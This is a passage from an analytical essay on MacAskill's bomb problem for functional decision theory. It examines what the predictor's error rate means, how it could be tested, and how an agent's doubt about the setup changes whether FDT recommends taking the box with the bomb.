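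The rewrite with the glitter bomb, from the same month, stipulates what the error rate measures. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a live bomb in Left, and the failure rate of one in a trillion trillion applies to this situation. The author drops the simulation as unnecessary. The standard formula holds, with the hours of cleaning as the fee. The rate can't be an average that includes easier predictions, such as what people do when Left is empty. It could still be an average over different agents, some of whom the predictor might predict much better than others.

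### Which agents the rate covers

The commenter who imagined two billion agents facing the bomb every day later withdrew that defence of FDT for this reason. He distinguished three things the failure rate could be:

- a tested frequency, obtained by checking an immense number of past predictions and finding that about one in 10²⁴ was wrong;
- an average over some assumed range of agents, which might not include any agent like this one;
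- an upper limit on the chance of error in every possible case.

He thought that only an upper limit on the error rate that held in every case could support taking Left. He also thought no such limit could exist, because an agent willing to harm itself could make every prediction false. He concluded that FDT couldn't recommend Left.

He seems to have had in mind a contrary agent who always does the opposite of the forecast. Such an agent rules out a limit on the error rate for every case only if the predictor forecasts the act itself. If she instead forecasts what agents do on seeing a bomb, she can predict the contrary agent. She might still fail to predict some agents, such as one that tosses a truly random coin when it sees a bomb. But an agent deciding whether to follow FDT only needs α, her error rate for Left-takers, to be low enough.

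The commenter had a better argument against relying on an average. FDT agents sometimes harm themselves too, since they take the bomb if they see one, and a low average might be little evidence of how well the predictor handles such agents. Suppose that one agent in 10²⁴ would take Left on seeing a bomb, and that the predictor forecasts Right for everybody without studying anyone. Her average failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, but she is wrong about every Left-taker, so α is 1 and a Left-taker is certain to burn.

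That example works because Left-takers are so rare. If f is their share of the agents that the average covers, the average error rate is

fα + (1 − f)β,

where β is the predictor's error rate for Right-takers. Since the second term can't be negative, α can be no greater than the average divided by f. If one agent in a billion is a Left-taker and the average is 10⁻²⁴, α is at most 10⁻¹⁵. With a $10 million loss, the Left-taking policy then costs at most $10⁻⁸ on average, and FDT recommends it easily.

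With that loss, an average of 10⁻²⁴ is enough to support Left whenever Left-takers make up more than about one in 10¹⁹ of the agents covered. An agent that thinks itself unusual can apply the same test to a narrower group, such as agents who take Left because they accept FDT. The narrower the group, the weaker the limit on α, but the average still supports Left unless the group is extremely rare. The commenter is right if the average includes no agents of this kind, because it then provides no information about them, but an average can be enough if it includes them even in tiny numbers.

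The rate might instead be the proportion of notes predicting Right that are false. If half of all agents are Left-takers and the predictor is nearly perfect about the others, α is again about 10⁻²⁴. If only one agent in a million is a Left-taker, the same proportion of false notes gives an α of about 10⁻¹⁸, because so few agents could receive a false note. That is a million times higher, but still far below the flip point for a $10 million loss.

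### What it would take to test the predictor

Versions of Newcomb's problem often include the assumption that somebody has good evidence of the predictor's reliability. The version that Maitzen and Wilson (2003) quote describes the evidence as "enormous" and adds that the predictor has studied the agent's personality and past behaviour in detail. For the bomb problem, we can calculate how much experimental evidence would be needed to establish a failure rate as low as the one stated.

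If the predictor errs with probability ε on each prediction, independently of the others, her chance of making n predictions without a mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the predictor's error rate is below 10⁻²⁴, a tester needs to see a faultless run so long that a predictor with that error rate would have only a 5% chance of producing it. That takes about 3/ε predictions, or 3 × 10²⁴. The universe is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old (13.8 billion years), so the tester would have had to check about 7 million predictions a second since the Big Bang.

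Measuring the error rate takes even longer than showing that it lies below a limit, because the tester has to wait for mistakes. After 16 mistakes, the estimate would be accurate to within about 50% (two standard errors). At a rate of 10⁻²⁴, seeing 16 mistakes would take about 1.6 × 10²⁵ predictions.

FDT needs much less evidence than this to recommend Left. *Laplace's rule of succession* gives a simple way to calculate how much. It starts from the assumption that every error rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before testing. After n predictions without a mistake, the probability that the next one will be wrong is then

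1 / (n + 2).

With a loss of $10 million, the exact flip point is 1 in 100,001. The probability of a mistake falls below this after 100,000 correct predictions in a row, which would take less than ten weeks at one prediction a minute.

More generally, the tester needs about D / c faultless predictions, which is the number of fees that would equal the loss. At the official value of $14.2 million per death, that is about 142,000. The commenter who withdrew his defence of FDT wanted to count the loss as the burning of all intelligent life in the universe, since the agent is the last person left. If we count that as eight billion deaths at the official value, the loss is about $1.1 × 10¹⁷ and the tester needs about 10¹⁵ faultless predictions, nearly a billion times fewer than 10²⁴.

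*Jeffreys's prior*, a common and reasonable alternative to Laplace's starting assumption, gives more weight to error rates near 0 and 1. For a $10 million loss, it halves the required number of predictions from about 100,000 to about 50,000. The choice of prior hardly matters compared with the gap between 100,000 predictions and 3 × 10²⁴.

Who takes part in the tests matters much more. The agent needs to know α, so the 100,000 predictions have to be about Left-takers. If the predictor forecasts the act itself, she could toss a coin and still have a perfect record with Right-takers, because either forecast would make itself come true. In a mixed group where one person in a hundred is a Left-taker, the tester would need about 10 million predictions to include 100,000 Left-takers.

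If the predictor forecasts what people do on seeing a bomb, her error rate is also hard to measure in practice. Whenever she predicts Left, she leaves the Left box empty, and nearly everyone takes it. Someone who only watches which boxes people take can't tell which of them would still have taken Left if they had seen a bomb, as she predicted. Her wrong predictions of Right are easy to count, because the bomb goes off. To count her correct predictions of Left, the tester would have to find out what the people with empty boxes would have done on seeing a bomb, perhaps by showing each of them a convincing fake one.

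MacAskill's agent can't do any of this, because the predictor is long dead and there is nobody else to test. The agent has to take the predictor's record on trust.

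## Judging whether the predictor erred or the agent misread its situation

By the terms of the problem, bombs are common, because the predictor plants one in Left for nearly every agent who would take Right. The one-in-a-trillion-trillion event is a bomb in front of an agent who would take Left, but an agent who looks into Left and sees a bomb may think that seeing any bomb is that rare.

How much the bomb should surprise the agent therefore depends on what the agent expected of itself. Let q be its *self-forecast*, the probability it gave, before looking, to taking Left on seeing a bomb. There are four possible cases:

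| What the agent would do on seeing a bomb | Prediction | Left box | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Right (wrong) | Bomb | qε |
| Take Right | Right (correct) | Bomb | (1 − q)(1 − ε) |
| Take Left | Left (correct) | Empty | q(1 − ε) |
| Take Right | Left (wrong) | Empty | (1 − q)ε |

The two cases with a bomb have a combined probability of qε + (1 − q)(1 − ε). The predictor has erred only if the agent would take Left, so by Bayes's theorem

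P(error | bomb) = qε / (qε + (1 − q)(1 − ε)).

If the agent thought itself equally likely to take either box, q = 0.5. The numerator is then 0.5ε and the denominator, the probability of seeing a bomb, is 0.5, which gives exactly ε. Seeing the bomb therefore does not change the probability of an error.

Suppose the agent was 99% sure it would take Left, and the predictor errs in 1% of cases. Among 10,000 such agents, 9,900 would take Left, and the predictor wrongly plants bombs for 99 of them. The other 100 would take Right, and the predictor correctly plants bombs for 99 of them. An agent who sees a bomb is equally likely to belong to either group, so the probability that the predictor erred is one half.

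### When the agent is wrong about itself

Once there is a bomb, the predictor has erred if and only if the agent would take Left. The formula therefore also gives the agent's new probability that it will take Left. In the last example, that probability falls from 99% to 50%. With MacAskill's predictor, an agent who started at 99% should end at about 10⁻²², because the predictor's forecast is far better evidence about what the agent will do than the agent's own opinion.

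So the first explanation to consider is that the agent will take Right after all. For a predictor error to be as likely as that, q must equal 1 − ε, meaning the agent was certain of taking Left to within one part in a trillion trillion. It is hard to see how anyone could be that certain. Even if the agent had rehearsed a thousand times with convincing fake bombs and taken Left every time, its chance of taking Right the next time would still be about 1 in 1,000 by Laplace's rule of succession. The probability of an error on seeing a bomb would then be about 10⁻²¹.

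Accepting FDT doesn't give an agent this kind of self-knowledge, because an agent can agree with an argument for taking Left and still be unable to pick up a live bomb. According to the 2026 rewrite with the glitter bomb, it is an empirical question whether a person could follow such a principle with their life at stake. In the accompanying story, an agent committed to taking Left at one point lunges for the other box and stops with its hand inches away.

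If the agent takes Left, this explanation fails. One commenter under *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, concluded that an FDT agent who reads the note and takes Left must be the unlucky victim of a bad prediction. The formula gives the same result, since setting q = 1 makes the probability that the predictor erred 1 for any error rate above zero. But both results assume that everything the agent believes about the predictor is true.

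### When the agent is wrong about its situation

Take an agent who is certain that it would take Left. If the description is right, it had one chance in a trillion trillion of seeing a bomb. It should compare that with the chance of seeing one because the description is wrong in some way:

- The predictor may be less reliable than stated, either in general or with agents like this one.
- The note may be false. Somebody else may have written it, or the predictor may have planted the bomb for a reason unrelated to her forecast.
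- The bomb may be a fake.
- The agent may be hallucinating or dreaming.
- The agent may have misunderstood the rules, as the defender of FDT did who accidentally reversed them in a post of July 2026.

It might also be the predictor's simulation, which on one reading of the story sees a bomb whatever it would do.

Suppose that before looking, the agent gave these rival explanations a combined probability of one in a million, and that if one of them is true, the agent has a one in ten chance of seeing this scene, with a live-looking bomb and a note predicting Right. The probability that a rival explanation is true and the agent sees this scene is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻²⁴ for a genuine error and the same scene. The agent should therefore think it is 10¹⁷ times more likely to have misread its situation than the predictor is to have made her one mistake.

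Those two inputs are guesses, but the result hardly depends on them. If the rival explanations would produce this scene only once in a billion times, the odds would still favor them by a billion to one. With the original one-in-ten chance, their prior probability would have to be 10⁻²³ for the odds to be even. The possibility of an unreliable predictor could alone account for the whole 10⁻⁷ if the agent assigns a one-in-a-million probability to the predictor's real error rate being one in ten.

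The size of the stated error rate matters much more. If the stated rate were one in 100, a predictor error would be 100,000 times as likely as all the rival explanations together. At one in 142,000, the flip point when a death is valued at the official figure, an error would still be about 70 times as likely. The odds are even at one in ten million, and below that rate the agent should attribute a misplaced bomb to its own mistake. For an agent who would take Left, the description therefore becomes harder to believe as the predictor's stated accuracy rises.

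Improbable things happen constantly, and they are grounds for suspicion only when a rival explanation makes them more probable. A shuffled pack of cards can come out in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, so whichever order appears was far less likely than an error by this predictor. That order is usually no evidence of cheating, because a cheat who stacked the pack would have had no particular reason to choose it. But a cheat might well arrange the cards in sequence, suit by suit, and an observer who saw that order after giving cheating one chance in a thousand should now be practically sure of it. A Left-taker who finds a bomb should be suspicious for the same reason, because the rival explanations make the bomb much more probable than the stated error rate does.

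Seeing the bomb has the opposite effect for a Right-taker. A bomb is almost certain if the description is accurate, but has only a one in ten chance if the agent has misread its situation, so seeing one lowers the probability of a misreading from one in a million to about one in ten million. This may be part of why people react so differently to MacAskill's story. Readers who imagine taking Right find nothing odd in the scene, while for those who imagine taking Left it should hardly ever happen.

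Most agents will be unsure what they would do. The table gives the probability of each explanation after the agent sees the bomb, with the same one-in-a-million and one-in-ten figures, and with the rivals equally likely to produce the scene whatever the agent's policy:

| Self-forecast (q) | The agent would take Right | The agent has misread its situation | The predictor erred |
|---|---|---|---|
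| 0.5 | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.99 | almost 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻²² |
| 1 − 10⁻⁷ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1 | 0 | almost 1 | 10⁻¹⁷ |

An error by the predictor is never the best explanation. If the agent's doubt that it will take Left is above one in ten million, it should mostly conclude that it will take Right, and if its doubt is lower, it should mostly conclude that it has misread its situation.

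This kind of doubt differs from the way FDT treats improbable cases. In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Abram Demski wrote that FDT "rejects" decision problems that are improbable by their own specification. He meant that FDT gives the burning agent only a trillion-trillionth of the weight when choosing a strategy. The calculation above is about whether to believe the problem's description, but an agent can believe it fully and still give the case that little weight.

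Another of Demski's principles does affect what the agent should believe. He held that nobody should state a decision problem without having in mind a way to put agents into it predictably. A predictor that really had this error rate would need about 10²⁴ attempts to put one Left-taker in front of a bomb. Lying about the predictor would be a far easier way to create that situation, and an agent who knows this has another reason to suspect a lie.

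### Mrs Stewart and the cards

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained the general rule in *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory* (Cambridge University Press, published online in 2012). His main example, in the section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, comes from an experiment that Soal and Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart guessed cards 37,100 times, with a one in five chance of being right each time. Luck alone would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly got 9,410, almost 26 standard deviations above that.

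Jaynes compared the hypothesis of pure chance with the hypothesis that Mrs Stewart had just enough telepathic power to be right 25.36% of the time, the reported rate. The data are about 10¹³⁶ times as probable under telepathy as under chance. Before seeing any data, Jaynes put his own odds on telepathy at about one in ten billion. Even so, if these were the only two possibilities, he would have had to give telepathy a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

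Jaynes didn't believe Mrs Stewart was telepathic, because he could think of perhaps a hundred other explanations for the report. The experimenters might have made mistakes in their records or left out her bad days. She might have used a small mirror to play a joke on them, or somebody might have invented the results. Jaynes called all of these "deception", whether or not anyone intended to deceive. Deception can produce 9,410 correct guesses as easily as telepathy can, so the data don't favour either explanation, and their relative probability depends on how likely each was to begin with. If all kinds of deception together had a prior probability of only one in a thousand, deception would be ten million times as likely as telepathy.

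More impressive data make chance a less credible explanation, but they mostly raise the probability of deception, so they don't help the case for telepathy. Jaynes concluded that advocates of telepathy would persuade scientists only by showing that deception, in all its forms, was less probable than telepathy. He added that later investigations of Soal's experiments supported the deception hypothesis.

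When a Left-taker sees a bomb, the possible explanations parallel those for an apparent case of telepathy. A correct prediction corresponds to chance, a genuine error to telepathy, and the other explanations to deception. An agent who considers only whether the predictor was right or wrong has to conclude that it erred, just as someone who considers only chance and telepathy has to accept telepathy. Including a third possibility changes the probability of an error by many orders of magnitude, even if that possibility seemed too unlikely to mention at first.

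The example also bears on how the agent came to trust the predictor, since Mrs Stewart was supposed to be a kind of predictor too. Suppose the agent has seen records of the trillions of trillions of faultless predictions needed to establish the stated rate. These records show that the predictor wasn't guessing. But if the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that someone faked the records, and faked records would look just as good, a longer run of successes doesn't reduce that chance.

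Jaynes had run into the same trouble with his own research. He and G. L. Bretthorst developed a method of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude over the usual one. Jaynes thought colleagues would have believed them at once if they had claimed a 50% improvement, but many found it more likely that the two were charlatans. They won people over by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves. MacAskill's agent can't test the predictor this way, because the predictor is dead.

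Reasonable disbelief can still be mistaken. When Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as folklore, and they changed their minds only after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that scientists could study. Similarly, about one Left-taker in 10²⁴ will meet a bomb because the predictor erred. If that agent reasons as Jaynes recommends, it will wrongly conclude that it has misread its situation. The same conclusion is right for nearly all Left-takers who see this scene, because they see it for some reason other than a predictor error.

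### How often careful estimates are wrong

The agent's prior doubt of one in a million has so far been an assumption. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide some evidence about how large such a doubt should be. They were concerned with scientific calculations that give a tiny probability to a catastrophe. Such a calculation gives the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. To find the probability that matters, one has to add the chance that the argument is unsound and the catastrophe happens anyway:

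P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument.

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe. The total chance of a catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe happens, the report is about a thousand times as likely to have been seriously flawed as to have been sound.

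The bomb calculation has the same form. Let X be a Left-taker's finding a bomb, and let A be the truth of the description. Then

P(X) = 10⁻²⁴ × (1 − 10⁻⁶) + 10⁻¹ × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷,

and almost all of this comes from the second term.

Doubt about the predictor's stated error rate can raise the overall probability of error far more than it can lower it, although the predictor could be either better or worse than stated. Ord and colleagues explain that when an estimate is already extremely low, practically any other value is higher. The possibility that the predictor never errs would reduce the overall probability by at most 10⁻²⁴, while a one-in-a-million chance that it errs once in ten cases adds 10⁻⁷.

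The paper also collects figures on how often careful people make mistakes. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 drug doses in 100 wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. None of these figures measures the chance that someone is wrong about a predictor, and many of the errors were trivial. But they make a one-in-a-million chance of misreading the situation look very low. If the agent puts that chance at one in a thousand instead, a misreading is 10²⁰ times as likely as a genuine predictor error.

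Mistakes also survive in carefully checked work. One influential analysis put the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The wider safety case did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the Earth's long survival, although nobody could have observed the alternative. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the formula needs a separate estimate of P(X | not A).

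According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano cited even smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, for a black hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider when he spoke at a conference. The paper objects that the chance of the estimate being wrong is much greater than the chance of disaster it gives, so the estimate can't settle how worried anyone should be. The predictor's failure rate is open to the same objection if somebody worked it out from a theory of how she makes her predictions.

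Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where such a derivation can fail. The background theory might be wrong, for instance if people's choices depend partly on events in the brain that no simulation can reproduce. The theory might be right but the model of this agent might leave something out, such as how it behaves when terrified. Or the computation might go wrong. They mention a bug in a standard Java search routine that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A simulation could have a similar fault that appears only with the rare agent who would take the bomb. The agent would need almost incredible confidence that each of the three parts is sound.

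If the failure rate comes from counting the predictor's actual mistakes, it already includes those caused by faults in her theory, model or computer. The agent can still doubt whether somebody counted the mistakes properly and reported the result truthfully. Ord and colleagues observe that an argument can allow for errors in its parts, but it can't fully allow for the possibility that the argument itself is mistaken.

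Small probabilities can still be known. The paper repeats Yudkowsky's remark that running a lottery requires reliable estimates of probabilities below one in a million. Independent arguments for the same conclusion also reduce the doubt, because all of them would have to fail. If the agent had eight sources for the predictor's failure rate, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all were wrong would be 10⁻²⁴, provided they were wholly independent. That is unlikely when they all describe the same dead predictor.

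Ord and colleagues also apply their argument to itself. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that this reasoning is misguided and that it should take the stated rate at face value. A Left-taker's probability of meeting a bomb is then 0.9 × 10⁻²⁴ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or about 10⁻⁸, which is still 10¹⁶ times the stated rate.

### Treating the description as evidence

MacAskill replies to doubts of this kind that a proposition in an agent's evidence has probability 1 for that agent. This reply would defeat the whole calculation if it covered the whole description of the problem. Suppose the agent's evidence includes the predictor's failure rate, the truth of the note and the presence of a live bomb. The rival explanations, on which the agent has misread its situation, then have probability zero. Error is the only explanation left, however improbable it was beforehand, so an agent who is certain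 to take Left should be certain that the predictor erred. This holds even if the rival explanations were more probable beforehand, just as someone who has watched a coin land heads cannot go on giving some probability to tails.

Whether the reply works depends on what the agent's evidence includes. The best candidate for inclusion is the bomb, which the agent can see in an open box. If the evidence includes the bomb's presence, it rules out fakes and hallucinations, but not an unreliable predictor, a false note or misunderstood rules. Even if these remaining explanations were together only a thousandth as probable as the original list, they would still be 10¹⁴ times as probable as a genuine error. MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when the agent is certain what each box will do, and an agent could be certain of that from looking at the boxes even if everything it had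 heard about the predictor was false.

The failure rate is a weaker candidate for evidence, because nobody can see it. On one view, a person's evidence is everything they know, including what they have learned from others. People ordinarily count as knowing things from sources that err far more often than once in a trillion trillion times, so on this view the agent might know the failure rate before it looks, and the rate would then have probability 1. But people can lose such knowledge. Someone whose flatmate has told them that the gas is off may know that it is off until they smell gas in the kitchen. Seeing the bomb threatens a Left-taker's knowledge of the failure rate in the same way. To keep the failure rate in its evidence, the agent would need a reason to go on trusting its source after seeing something that was almost impossible if the source was right.

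The agent could instead treat the failure rate as certain. In standard probability theory, no evidence can lower a probability of 1, so the agent would never doubt the predictor again. Suppose it watches ten other people who would take Left, and each of them finds a bomb. If the errors are independent, the stated rate gives this a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰. An agent that had allowed a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor errs once in ten cases would give it a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶, and would conclude that she is unreliable. The agent that is certain of the rate would have to believe in ten separate errors, and in an eleventh if it saw another bomb, which is hard to defend as a response to evidence.

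Without certainty, the agent would need to reduce the combined prior probability of the rival explanations below about 10⁻²³ before a genuine error became the better explanation. Better information about the predictor could achieve only part of this reduction, because all such information reaches the agent through its own senses and memory. Someone who checked one observation every second for 80 years and never found a mistake would have about 2.5 billion faultless observations. By Laplace's rule, the chance of a mistake in the next one would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even this person would have reason to trust their own eyes only to that error rate, which is more than fourteen orders of magnitude higher than the rate the problem attributes to the predictor.

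## Choosing a box when the description may be wrong

An agent that suspects it has misread its situation still has to take one of the boxes. The main danger is a *look-alike situation*, which appears the same to the agent but contains a real bomb whatever the agent's policy. For example, somebody might have planted a bomb out of malice and left a note blaming it on a prediction. Let m be the agent's *setup doubt*, the probability it assigns, before seeing the bomb, to being in a look-alike situation.

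### How much doubt the case for Left can survive

The policy version of FDT compares the two policies from before the agent looks, so it treats setup doubt as one more way of meeting a bomb. In a look-alike situation, the Left-taking policy costs D and the Right-taking policy costs c. If the description is accurate, they cost εD and (1 − ε)c, as before. The average costs are therefore

Left-taking: mD + (1 − m)εD

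Right-taking: mc + (1 − m)(1 − ε)c.

With a predictor this accurate, a Right-taker pays the fee in practically every case, so the cost of the Right-taking policy is practically c. FDT then recommends Left only if

m + (1 − m)ε < c / D.

The left-hand side is the total probability that a Left-taker meets a real bomb. With a loss of $10 million, it has to stay below 1 in 100,000 for FDT to recommend Left. The stated error rate contributes only 10⁻²⁴, so the recommendation depends almost entirely on m. If m is 10⁻⁴, a policy of taking Left costs about $1,000 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100, so FDT recommends Right. If m is 10⁻⁹, taking Left costs one cent on average, and FDT recommends Left. Making the predictor's error rate a trillion times higher would add only a thousandth of a cent to the average cost of taking Left.

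Among 10,000 Left-takers with m at 10⁻⁴, we should expect one to burn and the others to save about $1 million in total, which is too little if a death counts as a loss of $10 million. Among a billion Left-takers with m at 10⁻⁹, we should still expect one to burn, but the others save about $100 billion.

Setup doubt also greatly reduces the loss at which FDT switches from Left to Right. If the agent trusts the description completely, burning has to be as bad as losing $10²⁶ before FDT recommends Right. With setup doubt, the critical loss is about c / m. If the agent gives the description a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and expects to face a real bomb in a tenth of those cases, m is 10⁻⁷ and the critical loss is $1 billion. At the official value of $14.2 million per death, the Left-taking policy then costs $1.42, and FDT recommends Left. If burning is as bad as losing a thousand times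 that value, the policy costs $1,420, and FDT recommends Right.

Schwarz and a commenter on his review had a similar disagreement about blackmail in October 2022. Schwarz had objected that, under FDT, a victim should not pay $1 to avoid ruin. The commenter replied that an FDT agent will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer sometimes strikes regardless of the victim's policy. Suppose ruin costs $100,000 and m is the probability that the blackmailer strikes regardless. A policy of refusing costs $100,000 × m on average, and a policy of paying costs $1, so an FDT agent pays if m is above 1 in 100,000. The threshold is the same as for the $10 million bomb because the ratio of payment to loss is the same. If the blackmailer demanded $99,000, an FDT agent would pay only if m were above 99%. Schwarz accepted that the verdict depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but pointed out that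 an FDT agent still refuses to pay $1 to some blackmailers who are very reliable but imperfect. He is right about those for whom m is below 1 in 100,000.

The bomb problem is sensitive to doubt because the agent risks a great deal to save a little. The transparent Newcomb problem is much less sensitive, since the agent gives up only $1,000 to gain $1,000,000. Suppose the predictor is otherwise perfect, but there is a probability m that box B is full whatever the agent's policy. A policy of taking only box B brings $1,000,000, while a policy of taking both boxes brings $1,000 + $1,000,000 × m on average. FDT therefore recommends taking only box B as long as m is below 99.9%.

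A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* compared the bomb to a button that pays $100 and has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning whoever presses it. The commenter expected most people to refuse to press it because of a cognitive bias about small chances of terrible outcomes. But people can also refuse because they doubt the stated odds. Someone who sees a 1-in-10,000 chance that the button is deadly and counts death as a $10 million loss should not press it. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. FDT would then recommend Left for any error rate m below 1 in 10, and ordinary doubts about the setup would rarely change that recommendation.

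FDT's defenders usually analyse the bomb problem without including doubts about the setup. Abram Demski's defence of Left, for example, relies on the prior that defines the problem, which contains no look-alike situations. An agent who thinks it might be in one has a different prior, and should use that prior if it wants the policy with the best expected result by its own lights. Yudkowsky and Soares compare only agents whose models of the situation are accurate. They remark that giving an agent a model of checkers when it is playing chess would reveal little about its skill at making decisions. But an agent can have an accurate model of how FDT works and still be unsure about the predictor. In July 2026, one of the theory's defenders proposed a "pragmatic" version of FDT that allows for this by weighting the benefit of a link to the predictor by the probability that the link is real.

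### Doubts with opposite effects

Some ways of being wrong about the setup make Left more dangerous, and others make it harmless. The table shows roughly what each policy would cost if a particular doubt turned out to be justified, with a loss of $10 million:

| What is really going on | Left-taking policy | Right-taking policy |
|---|---|---|
| The description is accurate | almost $0 | $100 |
| Somebody planted a real bomb regardless of the prediction | $10 million | $100 |
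| The predictor errs once in ten cases | $1 million | $90 |
| The agent has the rules backwards, and she plants bombs for Left-takers | $10 million | almost $0 |
| Everyone sees a fake bomb, or hallucinates one in an empty box | $0 | $100 |
| The simulation saw an empty box | almost $0 | almost $0 |
| The agent is dreaming | $0 | $0 |

We multiply each of these costs by the probability of the doubt to find how much the doubt matters before the agent looks. A 1-in-10,000 chance of having the rules backwards adds $1,000 to the average cost of the policy of taking Left, which is enough to make FDT recommend Right. A 1-in-10,000 chance that the predictor errs in one case out of ten adds $100, which makes the two policies cost about the same.

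Each policy has almost the same expected cost if the bomb is fake as it does if the description is accurate. Suspecting a fake therefore gives the policy version hardly any new reason to take Left, except that it leaves less probability for the dangerous cases. The last two rows slightly favour Right because they reduce the fees a Left-taker can expect to save. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is dreaming, the Right-taking policy costs only $50 on average, so Left is better only if the total chance of meeting a real bomb is below 1 in 200,000.

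Doubt about whether the bomb is real has a clearer effect on an agent who ignores the predictor. Suppose an agent finds an open box containing what looks like a bomb and has no reason to think anyone predicted its choice. It can take that box for free or pay $100 for another. If the agent looks and assigns probability r to the bomb being real, its expected loss from taking the free box is rD. It should therefore take that box only if r is below c / D, which is again 1 in 100,000 when D is $10 million.

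An agent needs to be more than 99.999% sure that the bomb is a stage prop before taking the box, and few ordinary suspicions are that strong. An agent who is 99.9% sure would still expect to lose $10,000 by taking the box to save $100. CDT and EDT agents in MacAskill's problem should reason the same way if they doubt what they see, because for them the prediction no longer matters once they have looked.

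So most ordinary doubts favour Right, because taking Right wastes only $100 if Left is harmless, while taking Left kills the agent if the bomb is real. The commenter under MacAskill's essay who thought it more probable that the agent is misinformed about the predictor also concluded that it should take Right. The comment gives no numbers, and for the policy version of FDT the conclusion holds only if the agent's doubt was large enough before it looked. In another discussion, a participant wrote that even a tiny uncertainty makes Left too unsafe. If the loss is $10 million, that is true for a 1-in-10,000 chance of a look-alike situation but false for a one-in-a-billion chance.

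### The policy and updating versions compared

These policy comparisons use only the doubts the agent had before it looked. But seeing a bomb can greatly increase the agent's doubt about the setup, and the two versions of FDT treat this increase differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which agents "iterate over policies", but the formula in their paper compares single acts. The formula still uses the observation only to identify which output the agent is deciding, not to revise the agent's probabilities.

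In the paper's model of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy is a separate chance event, with a 99% probability that she is accurate. Her prediction depends on this event and on the agent's disposition. When an FDT agent imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction, but the predictor's 1% error rate stays the same. We can add doubt about the setup to the model as another chance event that doesn't depend on the output.

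In the transparent Newcomb problem, Yudkowsky and Soares keep the predictor's accuracy at 99% even though the agent already sees a full box. They value the output "take one box" at about $990,000 and the output "take both" at about $11,000. The first figure is below the $1,000,000 the agent sees because it includes the 1% of cases in which the predictor would have left the box empty. Under the same method, an agent who sees the bomb keeps using an error rate of 10⁻²⁴ and its original value of m. The formula therefore gives the same answer as the policy version.

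An agent using the updating version first revises its probabilities after seeing the bomb, including the probability that it is in a look-alike situation. It then imagines each possible output of its procedure and uses the revised probabilities to work out what the predictor would have done.

Suppose m is 10⁻⁹ and the agent's self-forecast q is 1 − 10⁻⁶, so before looking it gave itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking Right on seeing a bomb. Among a trillion such agents, about 1,000 are in look-alike situations and see a bomb. About a million others would take Right, and the predictor correctly plants bombs for nearly all of them. Genuine errors are rare enough to ignore. About 1,001,000 agents therefore see a bomb, and about 1,000 of them are in look-alike situations. An agent who sees a bomb should therefore raise its setup doubt from one in a billion to about 1 in 1,000.

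With a loss of $10 million, the updating version recommends Right, because the expected cost of Left is about $10,000 and the cost of Right is $100. The policy version still uses the original probability of one in a billion, which makes the expected cost of Left one cent, so it recommends Left. Their recommendations differ even though both versions use the same beliefs and the same account of how a prediction depends on a decision.

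An agent could also update more strictly, by holding the bomb fixed when it imagines its possible outputs. It would then burn whenever it took Left, so it would take Right regardless of what it forecast about its own choice, just like a CDT agent. The disagreement in the example concerns an agent that revises its view of the setup after seeing the bomb but still supposes that a different output would have led to a different prediction.

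### Why the updating version is unstable

The updating version's verdict depends on the agent's self-forecast. If we ignore genuine errors, the agent's setup doubt after seeing a bomb is

m / (m + (1 − m)(1 − q)).

The updating version recommends Left when this is below about c / D. For small values of m, that means the agent's prior chance of taking Right, 1 − q, has to be greater than about mD / c. With m at 10⁻⁹ and a loss of $10 million, the critical chance is 1 in 10,000:

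| Prior chance of taking Right (1 − q) | Setup doubt after seeing the bomb | Expected cost of Left | Recommended box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 1 cent | Left |
| 1/2 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 cents | Left |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ | $1 | Left |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | $100 | about equal |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻³ | $10,000 | Right |
| 0 | almost 1 | almost $10 million | Right |

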